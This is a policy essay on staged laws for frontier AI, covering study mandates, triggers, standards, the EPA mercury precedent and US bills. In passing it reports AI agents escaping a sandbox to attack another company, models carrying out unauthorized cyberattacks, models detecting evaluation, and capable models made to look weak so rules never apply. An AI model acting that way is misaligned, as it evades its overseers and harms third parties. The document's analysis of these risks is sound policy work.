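# Staged Legal Duties for Advanced AI: Studies, Technical Standards and Phased Obligations

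## What a staged law is and how its parts fit together

A staged law imposes its duties in steps. The later steps depend on dates, official findings, technical standards or other conditions that the legislature sets in advance. Legislatures use staged laws when they must regulate a technical risk before scientists agree about it. They used them for air pollution, chemicals, hazardous waste and ozone depletion, and some now use them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

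Frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Suppose a legislative committee wants to forbid the release of any model that could help an amateur shut down a power grid. The ban itself is easy to write, but developers would need to know which test a model must pass, what score counts as a failure and what to do with a model that fails. Nobody can yet answer these questions in a way that most experts would accept. The committee could write its best guess into law, where it would be slow to change, or wait while developers go on releasing models under no rule. A staged law lets the committee enact what it knows now (mostly who must report, who must study, and by when) and settle in advance how the rest will be added.

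### What the legislature does not know

The committee's ignorance comes in three kinds: whether a harm can occur, how to measure the danger, and which safeguards work.

Loss of control over AI is a current example of doubt about whether a harm can occur at all. Unlike the cyberattacks, which have happened, a model escaping human control altogether is still a worry about the future, according to the Associated Press account. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, that AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harms, and that experts disagree on how probable these are. Despite this disagreement, California added loss of control to its list of risks in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI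 laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Measurement is a separate problem, even where everyone accepts that the harm is possible. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, gives part of the reason: what a frontier model can do depends on its context, how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A reassuring result from one setup may therefore be weak evidence about another. Some developers also do little testing. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

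A case from the spring of 2026 shows that a danger can be fairly clear when the right safeguard is not. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then explored government review of such models before release, and in June settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies offer early access. On 12 June the government also barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second model, Fable. These three safeguards, adopted within about ten weeks, were quite different, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have used to rank them. Ziosi and colleagues find the same problem across the field, where emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

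It matters which gap in knowledge a law addresses, because a legislature probably can't fill every gap by ordering one study. Researchers could prove that models can help attack a power grid without being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They could also build an excellent test without knowing how to fix a model that fails it.

### A miniature statute

The Sample Act is an invented law that serves as a running example. In it, the Office is a government science office and the Institute is a standards body. Under the act, a frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million.

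1. By the end of Year 1 the Office shall report whether frontier models can give an amateur substantial help in attacking a power grid, and shall determine whether that risk warrants regulation.
2. From the start of Year 1 every developer of a frontier model shall publish its frontier AI framework and send the Office its test results on the question in clause 1.
3. If the Office determines that the risk warrants regulation, the Institute shall within twelve months publish a technical standard for testing frontier models for this risk and guarding against it.
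4. Starting six months after the standard appears, a large developer shall not release a new frontier model until an independent verification organization has judged its safeguards good enough under the standard.
5. If the Institute misses its deadline, a large developer shall give the Office 60 days to test each new frontier model before release. This duty ends when clause 4 takes effect.
6. Every two years the Office shall re-examine its determination and the computing threshold, and may change the threshold by rule. The Act ends with Year 8 unless the legislature renews it.

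Clause 1 is a study mandate, a legal order for a named body to answer a technical question, usually by a deadline. The Office starts with a question and a budget, gathers what evidence it can, and produces a report. Many study mandates end there, and nobody has to act on the report. Clause 1 also requires the Office to make a finding, an official determination that the law requires before its next step. Here, the finding is that "the risk warrants regulation".

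The Office cannot do this work from the outside, since developers hold most of the relevant evidence. Clause 2 therefore requires developers to hand over test results and company procedures, which provide material for the study and for a public record that outsiders can criticise. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several forms of such "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is so limited. Clause 2 can start at once because companies can hand over the results they already have without waiting for settled science.

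Under clause 3, the Institute turns the study and the test results into a technical standard, a written specification of how to test, build or manage something. A good standard makes clear to a tester which procedure to run and which result counts as a pass.

Clause 4 contains both a duty and its triggers. A trigger is the date, threshold, finding or event that brings a duty into force. It depends on a fact that somebody can check, such as the day the standard appeared or a company's revenue. The duty then binds a particular tier, which is a class of companies or models with the same set of duties. The Sample Act has two tiers. All developers of frontier models must report under clause 2, but only the large ones need outside approval before a release.

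The duty incorporates the standard and should change what companies do. To find out whether it has, a legislature can use either of two outside reviews, which are easy to confuse. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. If the company promised to test each model for cyberattack skills, the auditor looks for proof that it ran the tests, so a company with a weak framework can still pass every audit. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including whether those tests could have detected such skills. Clause 4 requires an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to do this work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would provide for licensing bodies of this kind.

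Clause 5 sets a default duty because agencies and committees run late. This rule, which lawyers call a "hammer", is written into the statute and applies automatically if the responsible body misses its deadline. Developers that want to avoid a 60-day wait before every release therefore have a reason to help the Institute finish on time.

This arrangement has a gap because Clause 5 applies only to a late standard. If the Office never makes its finding, the Institute's twelve-month period never begins, no default applies, and the Sample Act stays at the reporting stage until it expires.

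Clause 6 combines a review clause, which requires officials to re-examine rules or thresholds at set intervals, with an expiry clause (or "sunset clause"), which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Experience with the act may lead to a new threshold, a reversed finding or the end of the act. The review matters most after a "no" in Year 1, because without it, one early finding based on weak evidence could permanently keep clauses 3 to 5 from taking effect.

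### Statute, rule and standard

The Sample Act uses three kinds of text, which differ in who writes them and how hard they are to change.

The six clauses are a statute, which a legislature passes and only the legislature can amend. A rule, also called a regulation, is binding text that an agency writes under a power given by a statute. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues the final version. This can take years, but it does not need a new majority in two chambers. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the power in the statute.

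Clause 6 lets the Office replace the 10^26 threshold with another number by rule. If computing power turned out to be the wrong thing to count, the Office could not change the metric, and the legislature would have to amend the act. To avoid this problem, Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value.

Technical standards usually come from committees of specialists, often at private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary unless a law makes them binding, as clause 4 does with the Institute's. Ziosi and colleagues list several existing standards: ISO 31000 for managing risk in any organisation, ISO 14971 for medical devices, and ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 for AI. The AI standards mainly address narrow systems and largely predate frontier AI, so the Sample Act's drafters have to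 commission a new standard instead of writing an existing one into the statute, and they have to plan for it arriving late.

### Training compute and frontier AI frameworks

The threshold of 10^26 refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is a count, though people often confuse it with a speed (CSIS mistakenly describes it as operations "per second"). If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second without pause, they perform 10^19 a second in total and reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

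Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures the computing used in training, which is only an indirect sign of a model's danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, one objection was that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. The number of models covered also depends heavily on the threshold. The US state laws set it at 10^26 operations, while the heaviest duties in the EU begin at 10^25. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the higher figure and around fifteen between the two. On those estimates, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 raises the number of covered models from three to about eighteen.

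The frontier AI framework in clause 2, which some laws call a safety and security protocol, is a developer's written set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. In it, the developer describes how it looks for dangerous capabilities, what level of risk it will accept, what it does when a model exceeds that level, and how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. Developers generally have to update the document at least once a year and publish it, often with commercial secrets removed. The US bills that CSIS compared set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, and at more than $1 billion in damage.

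A company writes its own framework and decides in it how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers can require a framework long before anyone knows what a good one looks like, which probably explains much of why frameworks are popular.

### Who has legislated so far

The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. The Act places four broadly worded duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a voluntary Code of Practice is meant to fill in the detail. In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

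Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). It is a simple staged law whose duties start on set dates. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later.

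*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, also covers these three states. The count is slightly uncertain because LexBlog describes a broad AI bill that passed in another state in 2026 and touches on frontier models as well as chatbots and employment. It is still small compared with the 29 states that had enacted some kind of AI legislation by mid-2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

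Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to party leaders that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a "day-one plan" for regulation (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Bills were still in committee when Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) previewed the Congress that convenes in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

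A federal statute could also override some of the state laws, which is called preemption. The White House wants a statute that includes preemption, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 but dropped it. The state acts stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

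## When waiting for evidence is better than acting now

The committee worried about power grids can require safeguards now or wait for the Office's study. The harm may happen while it waits, but a rule written now may require the wrong practice, and officials would find that rule hard to change once companies had built their procedures around it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble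 with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, so much else depended on the car that control had become "costly and slow".

Collingridge thought people could still control technology, and he advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list other remedies he proposed that later writers tend to overlook, such as keeping several technical options open so that society does not rely on one.

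Regulators' record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can predict much of the damage. A new factory process, for example, may emit chemicals that scientists already understand. Regulators have struggled more with new mechanisms of harm and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. Frontier AI seems to fall mostly into these harder categories, although AI cyberattacks exploit the kinds of software flaws that security engineers have studied for years.

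According to Bommasani and colleagues, an international group of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, restated it in November. It argues that a government that responds too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious harm. It adds that cyberattacks by AI models have gone from hypothetical to documented in the past year.

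Some of this evidence arrived together with the harm, including the proof that AI agents could escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and compromise another company's systems. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A two-year illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. A safety duty costs *C* = 1 for each year it is in force and prevents all the harm. Without the duty, the harm is *L* = 9 a year if the danger is real and zero if it is not. The committee puts the probability that the danger is real at *p* = 0.15 and is planning for two years.

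Imposing the duty now costs 2*C* = 2. Never imposing it leads to an expected harm of 2*pL* = 2.7, so acting now is better than never acting.

Suppose instead that the committee waits a year for a study that is certain to give the right answer. The expected harm during that year is *pL* = 1.35. In the second year the committee imposes the duty only if the study finds that the danger is real, at an expected cost of *pC* = 0.15. The expected total is 1.5, which is less than the total for acting now. Waiting does better because there is an 85% chance that the committee never needs the duty.

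Real studies can run late or end without an answer. Let *r* = 0.5 be the probability that the Office reports in time. If no duty applies when it doesn't, waiting costs *pL* + *rpC* + (1 − *r*)*pL* = 1.35 + 0.075 + 0.675 = 2.1, and the committee would have done better to act at once. If the duty takes effect by default, waiting costs *pL* + *rpC* + (1 − *r*)*C* = 1.35 + 0.075 + 0.5 = 1.925, and is again the better choice. The rule for a failed study can therefore determine whether the committee should wait. Waiting is better only if the probability that the Office reports in time is above 58% without a default duty, or above 41% with one.

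A default duty is a sensible response to silence here because the burden of a year under the duty (1) is smaller than the expected harm of a year without it (1.35). If *p* were below one in nine, the burden would be larger than the expected harm, and the committee should decide that no duty applies by default.

Even with a perfect study, waiting is better than acting now only if *p* is below 0.2, and real estimates of *p* are far too imprecise to show whether a danger falls below that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues noted that experts looking at the same partial evidence in 2025 disagreed about whether some large-scale harms were decades away or might arrive within months.

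The calculation also assumes that an early duty stays for both years. If the committee could impose the duty now, run the perfect study alongside it, and drop the duty after one year if the danger proved unreal, the cost would be *C* + *pC* = 1.15, less than the 1.5 for waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if early rules are hard to remove. They often are, which is one reason some legislatures add expiry clauses.

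Collingridge would have favored the removable duty. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can estimate early in a technology's development how much of that ease is worth paying for. A government that plans to drop a duty after a year still has to pay for monitoring, and companies may have to build a compliance system and later discard it. If those extra costs exceeded 0.35, the committee would again prefer to wait.

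### Irreversible harm and rapid progress

The assumption so far, that the duty is just as useful in the second year as in the first, is a poor one for some AI harms. If a foreign government or a criminal group steals the weights of a dangerous model, the developer cannot get them back, and a security rule that takes effect the next year protects only later models.

Suppose that harm, once it starts, continues through the second year whatever the committee does. Even a perfect study would then come too late to help. Waiting costs at least 2*pL* = 2.7, compared with 2 for acting now, and a default duty adds the cost of a measure that no longer works.

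Suppose instead that capabilities grow rapidly. The harm can still be stopped, but better models triple it to 27 in the second year. Waiting for a study that is certain to report still does little harm, because the duty takes effect before the harm grows. But if the study leaves the question unanswered, waiting does much more harm than it would without that growth.

| Choice | Original case | Harm continues once started | Harm triples in year 2 |
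|---|---|---|---|
| Never impose the duty | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Impose it now for both years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for a study certain to report | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Wait, *r* = 0.5, silence means no duty | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.45 |
| Wait, *r* = 0.5, silence brings the duty in | 1.925 | 3.2 | 1.925 |

When the harm triples, a committee without a default duty needs to be 87% sure of getting its report before waiting makes sense.

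Fast progress can also make a study wrong. By the time the Office publishes, it may have tested models that developers have already replaced. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result may understate the danger. If the Office wrongly clears the models in three out of ten cases where the danger is real, waiting is still the better choice in the original case, with an expected loss of 1.86, but not when the harm triples and the expected loss rises to 2.67.

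Earlier regulators could often act late and still catch up with the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. But the article counts this pattern as a success only where the environment can absorb the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. For AI, regulators probably have to decide whether to wait or act separately for each harm. Waiting is easier to defend for a risk that grows visibly and responds to later rules than for one that could become irreparable during the study period.

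### How much proof a rule should need

"Evidence-based AI policy" became a slogan in the fight over California's S.B. 1047. In his 2024 veto, Governor Newsom said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and several members of Congress had urged a veto because they saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. That year, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. The argument for such a standard is strong when a rule is expensive and hard to undo. In the illustration, the committee that acts at once imposes an unnecessary duty 85% of the time.

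Whether to wait depends partly on what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators need not wait for observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They accept as evidence historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what earlier technologies already allow. For the power grid, this means comparing the damage an amateur could do with a frontier model to the damage an amateur could do with a search engine, and including only the extra damage in *L*.

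Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of proof can be used to delay action. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and they find the same appeal to uncertainty in later fights over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They do not say that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. Their stronger point is that waiting alone will not produce the evidence, because the companies that could produce it have reasons not to.

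In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sent users aggressive and threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that investigates a risk and records what it finds can therefore be worse off than one that never investigated. In the illustration, this would lower *r*, the chance that the study delivers anything.

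Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

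One objection is that fifteen requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. This reply is convincing for registration and basic documents, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take staff time and require access to sensitive systems. Another objection is that process rules make it easier to introduce harsher ones later. Casper and colleagues answer that any later rule would come from people persuaded by the evidence.

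The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues also use tobacco and oil companies as warnings, though they don't assume that AI companies have the same motives. They too recommend disclosure, incident reporting and protection for outside researchers. Both camps would probably support clause 2 of the Sample Act, which requires developers to hand over their test results. They are more likely to disagree about clause 4, which stops a release until an outside body approves the safeguards.

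California provides a small test of the concern that waiting for evidence delays regulation too long. The report that Newsom requested appeared about nine months after he vetoed S.B. 1047, and the state passed S.B. 53 later in 2025. The call for evidence thus delayed legislation by about a year and led to a law that requires companies to disclose more. This delay was short compared with the delay in regulating tobacco, but it is only one case, and S.B. 53 omits some of the stricter duties in S.B. 1047.

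### Building capacity first

A government can also spend the waiting period preparing to act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the staff, information channels and legal powers to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
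- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. An agency that begins hiring once a danger is obvious will still be recruiting when it needs to decide. The British government's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and even this is well below what Winter and Bullock think sensible. They also want companies to report to government, auditors to check those reports, and developers to protect model weights better. The burden can be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

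In the illustration, if better staff and more information raised *r* from 0.5 to 1, the cost of waiting without a default duty would fall from 2.1 to 1.5. The committee should therefore be willing to pay up to roughly 0.6 for this capacity, which is more than half the yearly cost of the duty. But 1.35 of the remaining 1.5 is harm in the first year, which the capacity does not reduce unless the government uses it.

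Winter and Bullock go much further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance that a measure does some good would justify its cost a thousand times over. But a small chance of a very small benefit can still be a bad purchase, and officials have to choose among measures that need the same scarce experts. Croy made a related objection to Collingridge, arguing that any decision closes some options and opens others, so we need more *useful* options, and identifying those takes some ability to predict. Winter and Bullock partly answer this objection by naming measures that would help in many different futures.

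Critics from opposite sides object to the plan. Libertarians fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out and rely on oversight by elected officials and on choosing powers that are hard to abuse, such as running tests and collecting reports. People who expect catastrophe soon think the plan is too weak. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) grants that someone confident in the benefits of strict regulation could reasonably want more, but says they should still prefer the plan to the status quo. One reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers. The essay gives no test for when to act, and a government could keep preparing long after it should have acted.

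### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

Even a government that is ready to act may regulate the wrong thing. Leicht made this case in *A Moving Target* in mid-2025, just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The EU first wrote its AI Act to cover AI systems in particular uses, then added training-compute thresholds and pre-release duties when powerful general-purpose models appeared. Developers next began to get better results by using more computing power while a model is running, which those thresholds do not measure. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows whether the law should regulate models, systems or companies.

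A poorly targeted rule can be worse than no rule. If the duty in the illustration removed only half the harm, imposing it for two years would cost 3.35, compared with 2.7 for doing nothing.

The usual remedy is to let an agency update the definitions. S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, as Winter and Bullock note, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. But changing the threshold would not fix a more basic mistake about what to regulate. The AI Act regulates models, and officials still struggle to say when a modified model becomes a new one with its own duties.

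Leicht doubts that staged laws, which delay the details until people know more, would meet his objections. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules, but Leicht argues that nobody can yet write a good condition. If the condition depends on an expert panel's judgment, companies cannot tell what will trigger the rule. If it depends on a test score, developers can train their models to the test, or make a capable model appear weak so that the rule never applies. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

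Leicht still supports transparency rules and more state capacity, and he warns that if capability jumps suddenly, waiting for visible effects on jobs or safety could mean acting too late. He objects to comprehensive regulation, so the disclosure laws that states have passed since he wrote do little to refute him. His doubts about expert panels do count against the Office's finding in clause 1 of the Sample Act. A legislature can avoid this problem by starting duties on fixed dates, as Illinois did, but those duties then begin regardless of the evidence.

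## Ordering a study, and tying consequences to its answer

If a duty is to depend on evidence, the law must order a study. The law's drafters have to specify the question, who answers it, what data that body can demand, when it must finish, and what follows from each answer.

### What the drafter has to settle

Clause 1 of the Sample Act combines an empirical question with a policy judgment. Researchers can test whether a frontier model gives an amateur substantial help in attacking a power grid. They could ask untrained volunteers to plan an attack on a simulated grid, give half of them the model, and compare the results. No experiment can show whether the risk "warrants regulation", because that depends on what regulation would cost, how much risk the public will accept and whether other laws already deal with the problem. Two officials could read the same test results, give opposite answers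 and both be obeying the law. A drafter can reduce such disagreement by listing the considerations that count, though vague wording is probably easier to pass.

Who conducts the study affects how far people trust the answer. A regulator has legal powers and knows the industry, but its head is usually a political appointee, so its conclusions may change with the government. An academy of scientists is harder to pressure, but it cannot order a company to open its files. The regulator can instead collect the data and have the academy review it. If nobody conducting the study has the power to demand data, they have to rely on published research and whatever companies choose to hand over.

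The mandate needs a deadline for the report and another for the finding, which drafters can easily leave out. It should also set out what happens if the answer is yes, if it is no, and if there is no answer. Congress faced all these choices in 1990, when it ordered a study of toxic pollution from power plants, and the courts are still dealing with the consequences.

### Mercury from power plants

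Coal contains traces of mercury. When a power plant burns coal, some of the mercury escapes into the air, settles on land and water, and turns into methylmercury, which builds up in fish. People absorb methylmercury mainly by eating fish, and it is most dangerous to a developing fetus.

The 1990 Amendments to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic emissions from most industries according to what the cleanest plants already achieved. The amendments treated power plants separately because other parts of the Act would soon require them to cut pollution for other reasons, such as acid rain, and those cuts might also remove much of the mercury. Section 112(n)(1)(A) therefore ordered EPA to study the health hazards that would remain. Under the text quoted in the Justice Department's *EPA v. New Jersey Petition*, EPA "shall regulate" the plants if it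 finds this "appropriate and necessary after considering the results of the study".

The Act required EPA to report within three years, by 15 November 1993. It set no deadline for the finding and no default outcome if EPA was late. Intervals in the timeline are rounded to the nearest month.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1990 | The Act orders the study | – |
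| February 1998 | EPA delivers it | 7 years 3 months |
| 20 December 2000 | EPA publishes its finding that regulation is appropriate and necessary | 2 years 10 months |
| 29 March 2005 | EPA reverses the finding | 4 years 3 months |
| 8 February 2008 | A federal appeals court strikes down the 2005 rule | 2 years 10 months |
| 16 February 2012 | EPA publishes the first standards | 4 years |
| 29 June 2015 | The Supreme Court rules that EPA should have considered cost | 3 years 4 months |
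| 25 April 2016 | EPA considers cost and repeats its finding | 10 months |
| 22 May 2020 | EPA withdraws the finding but keeps the standards | 4 years 1 month |
| 6 March 2023 | EPA restores the finding | 2 years 9 months |
| 7 May 2024 | EPA tightens the standards | 1 year 2 months |
| 24 February 2026 | EPA publishes its repeal of the 2024 changes | 1 year 10 months |

More than 21 years passed between the order and the first standards, and the study took only about a third of that time.

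According to EPA's Federal Register notice of its finding (2000), a draft of the study went to scientific reviewers in July 1995, already 20 months late, and EPA took another 31 months to finish it. The analysis of mercury relied mainly on a second EPA study, which the agency completed only in December 1997. Waiting for that second study probably delayed the first.

The final report named mercury from coal as the toxic pollutant of greatest concern, but EPA did not yet make a finding. It first ordered every coal-fired unit in the country to report on the coal it burned in 1999, and some units to measure their stack emissions. The National Academy of Sciences spent 18 months reviewing the health evidence, and in July 2000 it endorsed the dose that EPA considered safe. EPA estimated that about 7% of women of childbearing age were taking in more than that dose.

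The new data barely changed the estimate of total emissions. EPA now put them at 43 tons for 1999, compared with the study's estimates of 46 tons for 1990 and 51 for 1994. But the data replaced state averages with figures for each unit and showed which chemical forms of mercury the existing equipment captured. These details are more useful for writing a standard than for deciding whether to write one, so EPA could perhaps have made its finding in 1998 and collected the data afterwards.

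Even in 2000, EPA could not calculate how much of the mercury in fish came from power plants. It relied on a "plausible link" and its estimate that the plants caused about 30% of US mercury emissions from human activity. It answered yes for coal- and oil-fired plants and no for gas-fired ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Analysis and Background on the EPA's Proposed Rules*, the head of EPA reached this conclusion on 14 December 2000, five weeks before a new president took office.

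The positive finding put coal- and oil-fired plants on a list of industries for which EPA had to write standards within two years. EPA missed that deadline too. Under the new administration, EPA (2004) proposed either to write the standards or to revise the finding and regulate mercury under section 111, a more flexible part of the Act. In March 2005, EPA revised the finding and took the plants off the list.

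The appeals court rejected this in *New Jersey v. EPA*. Once an industry is on the list, EPA can remove it only by showing that no plant in it emits enough to endanger public health or the environment, and EPA had not tried to show this. The government asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but the next administration dropped the request in February 2009. EPA (2011) then proposed the standards it had owed since 2002, and issued them the following February. The attempt to avoid section 112 had taken more than seven years, counting from the 2000 finding.

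### Two undefined words

The 2012 standards led to a dispute about what "appropriate" means. EPA had called regulation appropriate because the emissions were dangerous and equipment could reduce them, and necessary because the Act's other requirements would not remove the danger. It left cost out of this decision. EPA planned to consider cost later, when it chose how strict the limits should be, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in court that Congress had wanted the decision to rest on scientific studies.

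In *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA must consider cost before deciding whether to regulate. EPA had estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of the benefits from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves. But the equipment that removes those pollutants also removes fine soot, and counting the lives this saved raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Court let the agency decide how to account for cost.

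That choice determined the answer. In its *Supplemental Finding That It Is Appropriate and Necessary* (2016), EPA took cost into account and again said yes. In its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020), it compared the cost mainly with the benefits of cutting toxic pollutants and said no. It restored the finding in a 2023 notice. Between 2001 and 2021 the White House changed parties four times, and each time EPA under the new president eventually reversed the previous answer, a pattern that the science of mercury cannot explain.

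The 2020 reversal had little practical effect, however, because the plants had already installed their controls by mid-2018. According to a timeline by Harvard's environmental and energy law program, utility trade groups and labor unions asked EPA to keep the standards because undoing them could put that investment at risk. The law also protected the standards, since EPA could add an industry to the list by finding regulation "appropriate and necessary" but, after the 2008 ruling, could not remove it just by reversing that finding. A legislature that expects hostile successors can make a finding in favor of regulation harder to reverse than to reach. The drawback is that a mistaken finding also becomes hard to correct, which was Collingridge's worry.

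The current dispute concerns only the 2024 changes, which cut the limit on fine particles from coal plants by two thirds and required continuous monitoring. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) repealed them as too costly or based on too little data. It kept the 2012 standards and expressly left the finding unchanged. The repeal took effect on 27 April 2026, according to FedCenter. Environmental groups and a coalition of states, cities and one county had already sued, and at the end of May the parties were arguing over whether to pause the case.

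Power plants' mercury emissions have fallen by more than 90% since the standards took effect in 2015, according to *Coalition Sues Trump EPA Over Illegal Repeal of Mercury and Air Toxics*, a statement from EDF, an environmental group and one of the plaintiffs. The standards probably didn't cause the whole decline, since many coal plants closed in the same period.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

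Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to study frontier AI through an evaluation program created within 90 days of enactment. The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

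The program would offer classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a system to deceive its operators, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. The definition of loss of control includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which seems to cover ordinary software bugs. Read literally, the definition would make the likelihood of an incident close to 100% for every system, so the department would have to choose a narrower question itself.

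The bill's data powers are much stronger. Every covered developer must take part in the program and, when the Secretary asks, hand over what the program needs. This can include:

- the system's code and its weights
- the data used to train it
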